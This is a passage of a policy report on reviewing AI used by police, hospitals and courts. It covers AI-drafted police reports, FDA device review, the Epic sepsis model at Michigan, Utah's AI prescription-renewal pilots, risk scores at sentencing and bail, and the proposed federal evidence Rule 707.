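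Searching recorded footage for a face falls outside the rule and under the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. Police can therefore film a crowd one day and search the recording the next under looser conditions, subject to data-protection law. A judge who hears only from the police may also have little basis for refusing a request. But national authorities must report each year how many requests were decided and with what result, so the reports should in time show how often judges refuse, a figure that American ordinances seldom produce.

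### Police reports drafted by AI

Reviewers have had more trouble with general-purpose models than with facial recognition, which does one job. Police have begun using these models for paperwork. Axon, best known for Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses an OpenAI model to turn body camera audio into a draft report. Draft One does not monitor anyone, so a surveillance ordinance may not apply to it. But prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and officers use them to refresh their memories before testifying.

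Police departments buy AI report-writing tools mainly to save time. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and colleagues tested whether one such tool does so in a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024 as *No Man's Hand*. They registered their plan in advance and compared how long officers took to write reports with and without the AI. The trial covered 755 reports and a patrol division of 85 officers, and the AI made no significant difference to writing time. A second analysis, of about 6,000 reports written over a full year, also found no significant difference.

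One likely reason is that an officer who used to write a report now has to read one, correct it and add what the microphone missed. The trial took place in one department with a model that is now old, and later models may do better. It also did not show whether the reports were more accurate. But police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time saving when they tried Draft One for three months, and they decided not to buy it. A very simple review had stopped a deployment. The department had said what the product was for, tried it before signing a long contract, and checked whether it had worked.

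Accuracy is harder to check because an officer's memory and the AI's draft soon become mixed. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft. If the video contradicts a sentence in a report, a defence lawyer would want to know whether the officer wrote that sentence or failed to delete it from the AI's draft.

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, regulates police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must include a disclosure that names the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the contents are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings were used to write the report. These rules allow a court to investigate a single bad report. They don't require anyone to approve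 the system, count its errors or find out whether it saves time, so a department could comply for years without learning whether it should have bought the product.

### What a fuller review would demand

The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, has written a model law for American states that would go much further. It applies to AI that police use to investigate, prevent or respond to crime, if the system can affect people's rights or safety. Its list of abilities that count includes identifying people and "creating, summarizing, locating, and/or analyzing evidence", which seems broad enough to include drafting reports. It also covers police use of privately owned systems, such as a homeowners' association's cameras.

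The model law would make any use without authorisation unlawful. The state legislature, a local council or a new state regulator could give permission. A state could also approve a broad category of technology and let each police department choose its own tools within it, preferably after public comment. This last option is the weakest, because the department that wants the system also makes the decision.

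A department that wanted to use Heron to draft reports would first have to write down the purpose, who will use the system and when, what decisions it will support, and which uses are forbidden. If the approved purpose is drafting reports of minor thefts, an officer who uses Heron to summarise a murder interview is outside it. A purpose like "improving efficiency" would be too vague for a reviewer to check. The department would then have to show that Heron performs as expected, set out its expected benefits, and estimate its costs and risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The regulator would require suppliers to provide test results for the different groups of people in the area.

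The group's commentary suggests a one-year limit for assessing technology already in use. San Diego's experience suggests that such a deadline needs to be enforced. Under the model law, the regulator could investigate complaints, demand records, award damages and, if people face serious harm, order a department to stop before a case is over. The regulator's members would include the state's public defender and civil-rights groups as well as the police.

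The department would have to keep checking whether Heron's purposes, conditions of use, benefits and costs had changed, and report what it found. If the benefits no longer justified the costs, the regulator would have to make sure the department stopped using it. In Manchester, that would have meant asking whether a report-writing tool was worth using if it did not save officers any time.

The model law also has weaknesses. A department could get a waiver if its system is "substantially similar" to one already approved. This is risky for products built on general-purpose models, because two that look alike can behave differently after an update. The Policing Project also prescribes no method for weighing benefits against costs, because experts have not agreed on one. A determined department could therefore list benefits it only hopes for and call the risks manageable. Requiring it to quantify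 the expected benefit in advance, such as the minutes an officer should save on each report, would make that harder.

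## Deployment review in hospitals

American police forces could buy Draft One without any outside agency having checked that it worked. Hospitals have more protection, because the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it in the United States. The FDA considers one stated use at a time, and its process is the most developed system for reviewing AI by use. The process controls what companies may sell, but it does little to establish whether a product works in the hospital that buys it, and it doesn't cover most general-purpose models.

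### Approval for a stated use

Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker has to state this *intended use*, including which patients it covers and who will act on the results. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in adults' brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan, so if the software misses a bleed, the diagnosis is delayed. If the company later wants the software to declare some scans clear without anyone reading them, that is a new use and needs its own evidence, because a patient whose bleed is missed could die.

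Most AI devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 96% of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list had come this way. This route often requires no new clinical trial, so authorisation is weaker evidence that patients will benefit than approval of a new medicine.

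The list of FDA-approved AI medical devices had grown to 1,614 by its 4 September 2026 update, and 76% of them were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few devices in many of the specialties that provide much of the country's care. Software that reads scans suits this kind of review because it has one kind of input and experts can usually agree on the right answer.

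### Updates agreed in advance

Makers generally have to apply again when they significantly change a device, unless the FDA has already authorised the change under a *predetermined change control plan* (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The agency published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

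A plan describes the changes the maker intends, sets out how the maker will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the brain-scan software, the company might plan to retrain on images from two new makes of scanner. The company would state in advance which images it will test on, what share of bleeds the new version must find and how many false alarms it may raise. The company couldn't use the plan to release a version that fails these tests. It would still need a new application for the software to read children's scans.

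The plan's main advantage is that the company and the FDA settle the pass mark before either has seen the result. But the plan depends on the company controlling its software. A firm that builds a diagnostic product on Heron, Larkfield's general-purpose model, can't describe what Larkfield will change next year. It would need Larkfield to keep an old version running, or have to test each new version before switching.

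### Decision support outside the device rules

In 2016 Congress removed some software for doctors from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. The training company CITI Program notes that software that advises patients directly generally remains a device.

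The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance was strict about software that gives one recommendation instead of several options, and critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said that some of the guidance's limits had no basis in the statute. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now refrain from enforcing its device rules on such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The maker will therefore usually be the first to decide whether its product qualifies, just as federal agencies decide whether AI is the "principal basis" for their own decisions.

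The condition about independent review is hard to apply to a language model. If software warns that a drug is unsafe for people with kidney disease, a doctor can look up the guideline. Heron could link every line of its summary of a patient's record to the original note, which would let the doctor check what the summary includes, but the links would not reveal an allergy that Heron had left out.

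### The sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not authorised it. A hospital considering the model could see Epic's own figures and the many other hospitals using it.

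*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (6.6%).

They measured overall accuracy by the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the figure in Michigan was 0.63.

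A ward also needs a score at which the alarm goes off. At the threshold the researchers studied, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and correctly stayed silent for 83% of those without it. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays. For 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
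| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model misses two of every three sepsis cases, and staff have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one true case. In every 1,000 hospital stays, it correctly flags 22 patients and raises 159 false alarms. Doctors had spotted most of those 22 themselves. Wong and colleagues found only 183 stays, about five in every 1,000, in which the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

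Finding five patients with an untreated, life-threatening condition might still justify the alarms on a well-staffed ward, but where one nurse covers the night, staff may learn to ignore them. Epic's figures could not have shown whether the alarms were worthwhile at a particular hospital, even if the model had performed as well in Michigan as those figures suggested.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. If so, a hospital that switched the model on without tuning it could not rely on Epic's figures. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started recommending that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data. Local training should improve the model's accuracy, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model,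 so one hospital's results are a poorer guide to how the model will perform at another.

A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests why the original model had looked better than it was. Using records from before the overhaul, they found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted just those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. They suspected that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they had ordered. If so, some of its warnings came too late to be of much use.

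*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem with the model at Michigan's hospital. In April 2020 the hospital turned the model off because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Nobody had altered the software, so a review that reopens only when a supplier announces an update would have missed the problem. A hospital therefore also needs to watch for changes in its patients and in how often the model raises alerts.

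### Which hospitals check for themselves

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% used predictive models, most of them from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked them for bias.

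Hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to check whether their models worked locally. An independent hospital that had little money and bought its model from its records supplier was therefore among the least likely to know. Its patients may also differ most from those in the developer's data, which tends to come from large health systems.

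These figures are three years old. A federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), put the 2024 shares at about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that ran one check years ago can answer yes.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to check a model for bias quickly on their own, however much effort they make. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would have about 133 cases. If the model caught 33% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the model is poor. But a minority group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have only about 13 cases. The margin for that group would be about 26 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 59%. To find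 out whether the model works equally well for the group, the hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals' or wait years, while the model and the patients change.

### General-purpose models on the ward

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. This is hard to confirm from the agency's own records. An earlier copy of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* said the agency was still working out how to identify devices that contain language models.

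Clinicians use such models anyway. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the state's medical board, lists several benefits "available now": software that writes notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, a service called OpenEvidence that answers clinical questions, and help with paperwork and billing codes. Makers can present these products as office tools or reference works, or design them to fit the exemption for decision support. A wrong dose in an AI-written note can still harm a patient if the next doctor trusts it.

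Intended use is also a poor way to control a product that responds to almost any request. Larkfield might sell Heron to hospitals only for summarising records, but a tired doctor can still ask it what is wrong with a patient, even if Larkfield's claims stay the same. The FDA regulates what companies sell and generally leaves doctors to decide how to practise medicine, so only the hospital is in a position to notice. It could log what staff ask Heron and have a doctor read a sample each month. If many of the questions were about diagnosis, the hospital would know that Heron was also deployed for a use nobody had reviewed.

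### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions, a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company if the authority that enforces those rules agrees. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, the company whose system renews the prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026 and covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

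The contract, published as the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes each step of a renewal. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

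Doctors' checks are meant to become lighter as evidence accumulates. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar plan for a riskier task. In October 2026 Utah was applying it to first prescriptions for acne creams, issued by a company called Nolla Health.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A doctor approves every prescription, for 100 patients |
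| 2 | The AI sends renewals itself; doctors review every decision afterwards, for 1,000 patients | The AI issues prescriptions itself; a doctor reviews them daily, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

Doctronic's first stage originally covered 250 patients in total, so the system could have started renewing a blood thinner by itself after 250 renewals of other drugs. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must still approve the move to stage two. The office has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which controls heart rhythm.

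The stopping conditions are looser. Doctronic must report monthly and disclose any complaint or harm it learns of, and either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The contract lists several things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. The rules for Nolla's kind of pilot are stricter. Doctors must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before the pilot can advance, and if a patient is severely injured, every prescription immediately goes back to a doctor. Utah seems to have learned from its first agreement, and it would make sense to add these terms to any extension of Doctronic's.

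### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

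For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and a doctor would want more information before signing 65 of them. In stage two, those 65 prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them. The AI would refer 280 patients, 87 of them unnecessarily.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure from the same data, reporting that either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the extra review could only raise the figure. The choice of figure matters because 91% would fail the test Utah later set for Nolla, while 97% would pass.

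State officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is a fairer standard than perfection. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to the patient's full health record, and the officials' slides list better access among the pilot's improvements. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

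About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found that people who tried to trick the system might succeed, but the office judged the danger to ordinary users small. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of it for later stages. Putting safety first is sensible, but Utah will need to know whether more patients keep taking their medicine before it can decide whether the remaining risk is worth accepting.

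### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. The state refused a day later, pointing out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

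That answered the demand for immediate suspension, but not the board's worry about the later stages. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Officials have since set up a working group with the board, which now sees new proposals before approval. They could easily have done this before the first agreement.

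Responsibility for mistakes is less clear than the state suggests. In the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Yet the state says in its published answers that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that professional standards for those doctors are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and companies must carry insurance or cover their own losses, but the named doctor may have little reason to look closely at the renewals.

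Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Doctronic already hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The state has about 40 other proposals to consider, and it went from renewals to first prescriptions within a year. Each of these steps needs its own agreement or a written amendment, which is a safeguard provided the office has enough staff to examine them all.

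Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needed FDA review. The same question applies to Doctronic, since its system deals directly with patients. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The companies therefore depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene, and patients use software that hasn't had the federal review that software for reading brain scans would normally get.

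Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing framework for AI that increasingly does a clinician's job, with common standards for when it is ready to practise. Utah's officials are considering something similar as one long-term option. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" like a junior doctor's supervised years, and the licensing division would discipline it afterwards. This would resemble a doctor's professional licence more than permission to release a model. Unlike a doctor, however, an AI could be replaced overnight after finishing its residency, so the state would have to decide which updates require a return to supervised practice. The FDA's change control plans would be a good starting point.

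## Deployment review in courts

A court that buys Heron answers to far fewer people than a hospital that buys it, which has to answer to regulators, insurers and sometimes a judge. Courts also rule on AI that others have used, as they did when Ed Bridges challenged police use of facial recognition in Cardiff. A court can be good at reviewing other people's software and bad at monitoring its own, or the reverse, because questioning software in a hearing is very different from overseeing it in daily use.

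### Risk scores at sentencing

American courts were using software to inform their decisions long before chatbots. Some of this software produces risk scores, which use facts such as past arrests to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The best-known case about these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor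 used them to argue about the sentence anyway, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that Northpointe's secrecy kept him from checking whether the scores were accurate, that using them meant judging him as a member of a group, and that his sex affected them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him on all three points. It held that a judge may use COMPAS as one factor in diverting a low-risk offender from prison, in assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and in setting the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

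A judge would probably struggle to keep these uses separate, because finding that someone can't live safely in the community will often mean sending that person to prison. A judge can also nearly always find another reason for a sentence. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and although that may be true, nobody can check it.

The court also required any background report that contains COMPAS scores to include written warnings for the judge. These state that Northpointe has kept its method of weighing the factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minority offenders. They also state that nobody had yet validated the scores on Wisconsin's population, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The warning about groups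 matters because, according to the state's own corrections department, a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

These warnings are useful but a poor substitute for a review. Michigan Medicine could test its sepsis alarm on its own patients, whereas a trial judge who reads that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin can't validate it and has a defendant waiting to be sentenced. The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that jurisdictions using such tools must be able to monitor them, but let judges keep using the scores in the meantime.

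### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

Validation would still not have shown how judges would use the score. Suppose a score correctly marks 600 of 1,000 defendants as safe to release before trial, and judges already release 400 of those 600. With the same accuracy, the score would lead to 200 more releases if judges always followed it and no more if they ignored it.

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of every bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. One possible reason is that judges can drop the demand for money for defendants who would have paid it anyway. More defendants then missed court dates or committed crimes while awaiting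 trial. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends.

The changes also faded. The Intercept (2020), citing Stevenson's study, reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. A researcher at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy had also noticed judges overriding the scores. Years after the reform, a defendant's chances of release without money bail still depended heavily on the county. *Justice on a Budget*, in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that only 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released this way in 2018.

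A laboratory test of the score could not have predicted any of this. A one-year pilot would have made the policy look better than it turned out to be, so a court that adopts a risk score should keep measuring for several years how its judges use it.

Kentucky is only one state, but other researchers have also found that judges don't use these tools consistently. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) ask why decision-makers so often use them inconsistently. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) connects judges' use of pretrial scores to their concerns about legitimacy. A score that misrepresents the risk can damage the standing of a judge who relied on it, so judges may have good reasons to limit their reliance on the scores.

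The form of the advice also affects judges' decisions. Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the risk predictions that judges received stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The judges' decisions shifted with the recommendations. A reviewer who checked only the predictions' accuracy would have seen no difference between the two versions.

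Kentucky has also tried removing judges from some decisions. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) examined a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The two Kentucky reforms covered different defendants, so their results aren't directly comparable. But under an automatic rule, judges can't return to old habits, though there is also nobody to notice an unusual case. Legislators have to decide whether 43% less time in detention is worth the extra missed hearings, since an accuracy test can't settle that.

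### Chatbots in judges' chambers

A defendant's lawyer can see a risk score because it appears in the case file, but a general-purpose model can influence a ruling without anyone outside the judge's office knowing.

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew or replaced orders after lawyers spotted errors in them. Julien Neals's ruling in a New Jersey securities case contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, about a state law against diversity programmes, named people who had nothing to do with the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley made public that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help write the draft. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

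Lawyers can also bring such errors into a court. In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two decisions that do not exist. The trial judge had apparently signed a draft prepared by the husband's lawyer. The problem persisted into September 2026, when misuse of AI tools was among the most discussed topics at a meeting of federal judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

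Citations to invented cases are probably the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. But if the court that bought Heron gets a summary that leaves out the losing side's best argument, the ruling may still read well. The losing side might suspect that the judge never considered the argument, but it would have no way to find out why.

Under Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which took effect in September 2025, any California court that doesn't ban generative AI must have a written policy on its use. The policy must forbid staff from putting confidential information into public AI systems or using AI to discriminate unlawfully. It must also require them to take reasonable steps to check the output and correct mistakes, and to tell the public when AI has produced all of a published work.

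The disclosure duty is narrow, since a clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft arguably no longer has to disclose the use of AI. The rule covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. California has a separate, advisory standard for judges who are deciding cases.

New York went further in an interim policy of October 2025, which covers judges as well as staff. They may use only AI products that the court administration has approved, and they must be trained first. This is close to deployment review, because someone has to examine a product before a judge can use it. But a chatbot approved for "court work", like the assistants in federal agencies, has no single use to review.

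Both states' policies regulate how careful people should be, which is sensible, but Neals's chambers already had a rule and an intern broke it. Neither policy requires a court to count errors or find out whether the AI saves time. A court could learn more by having a clerk check a sample of Heron's summaries against the full filings each month, as the nurse would on the hospital ward.

Some judges would rather let each chambers decide such matters. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reports on a panel of three judges. The report's headings favour practical guardrails over blanket bans and keep final accountability with a human. Everlaw, which hosted the panel, sells AI tools to lawyers. Still, a ban that staff ignore is worse than a rule they follow, because nobody checks AI-assisted work that is officially banned.

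### Proposed Rule 707

When AI output is offered as evidence, the court has an advantage over most other reviewers because the opposing party has every reason to find fault with the output. American federal courts already have a test for expert witnesses in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but it doesn't clearly apply when no expert presents the output. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The other side can't cross-examine the program.

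Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by covering AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Under the May 2026 revision, the party would have to show that the evidence will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. It would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough.

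Suppose a prosecutor wants to use Heron's output as evidence that a defendant wrote an anonymous threat. Under the draft's explanatory note, the judge would ask whether Heron's training data were representative enough and whether anyone had validated Heron in similar conditions, here on messages as short as the threat. The judge would also ask whether independent evaluators had tested Heron, whether the defence could get access to it, and whether anyone could reproduce the result. The evidence could fail on that last question if Larkfield has replaced the version that produced it. If nobody can explain how Heron produced the output, the judge should usually exclude it, unless an expert can show how Heron was trained and that its error rate is low.

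The test in the proposed Rule 707 is demanding, and better than most of the reviews that police forces or hospitals carry out themselves. But it would apply only at trial, because the federal evidence rules mostly don't govern bail or sentencing. Even if adopted, the rule wouldn't cover a risk score like the one used at Loomis's sentencing.

The rule is also far from finished. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already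 allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee rewrote the rule but decided to hear from technical experts before publishing it again. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* listed issues for it to cover. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

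The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Someone who calls a video fake would first have to produce some evidence of it, and the party offering the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine. The committee doesn't think the rule is needed yet. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake claim. The committee plans to keep a draft ready, which is a sensible way to handle a technology that changes faster than the rules. But the draft still needs public comment, and Furman's committee noted that even if it had been published in summer 2026, it would not have taken effect until December 2028.

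### Errors that no single case reveals

A judge who hears a challenge to one piece of AI evidence can catch faults that show up in the case itself, such as a blurred photograph, a program used for something its makers never tested, or an expert who can't explain the result. But the judge usually can't tell from a single case that a fault affects one group of people slightly more often than others.

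If a voice-matching program gives the wrong answer for one in ten speakers with a particular accent, and 300 courts each hear one case involving such a speaker, about 30 courts will be given a wrong result, but none will see more than one. To show the fault, each defendant has to find an expert, get access to the program and pay for the tests. If one succeeds, the judge may exclude the evidence, but that ruling doesn't settle the matter for other courts, so the next defendant may have to prove the same fault again. Many defendants never get that far because, like Loomis, they plead guilty.

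Judges can also reach different answers on similar questions. Furman's committee discussed a New York appeal court that excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a federal court in Virginia that admitted one on a witness's testimony despite a credible challenge. The facts differed, but the committee's reporter, the professor who drafts its rules, thought the proposed deepfake rule would have changed both results. Appeal courts reduce such differences over time, but they generally defer to trial judges on whether an expert method is reliable, so opposite rulings on the same program can both survive appeal.

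Reviewing the same program in more than one case has some value, because a new judge may see a fault that the last one missed, and a program that failed in 2024 may deserve another hearing after its maker fixes it. But it is wasteful to make every defendant start from nothing. A public register of reliability rulings, with the test results and the exact version of the software, would let later defendants build on earlier challenges. Courts could also appoint a neutral laboratory to test widely used programs, much as the National Physical Laboratory did for police cameras in South Wales. Its findings wouldn't bind any judge, but they would help courts see patterns that aren't visible in a single case.

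### Who can review a court's own tools

Most of the bodies that review other organizations' software are a poor fit for reviewing a court's. The government prosecutes crimes and defends lawsuits, so a ministry that could switch a court's tools on or off, or adjust their settings, would have influence over cases in which the government is a party. A mild form of this has already happened in Wisconsin, where the Department of Corrections, part of the executive branch, chose COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers. The scores then reached judges through the background reports, though no court had chosen the product for sentencing.

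Leaving each judge to decide alone isn't much better. A judge who relies on Heron every day may find it awkward to rule that Heron's evidence is unreliable. Judicial independence exists to protect parties from outside pressure on a decision, so it is a weak reason to stop anyone measuring whether a summarising tool leaves things out.

| Reviewer | What it can review without deciding cases | Main weakness |
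|---|---|---|
| Appeal court | A single ruling and the reasons for it | Sees only what someone appeals, and rarely the software |
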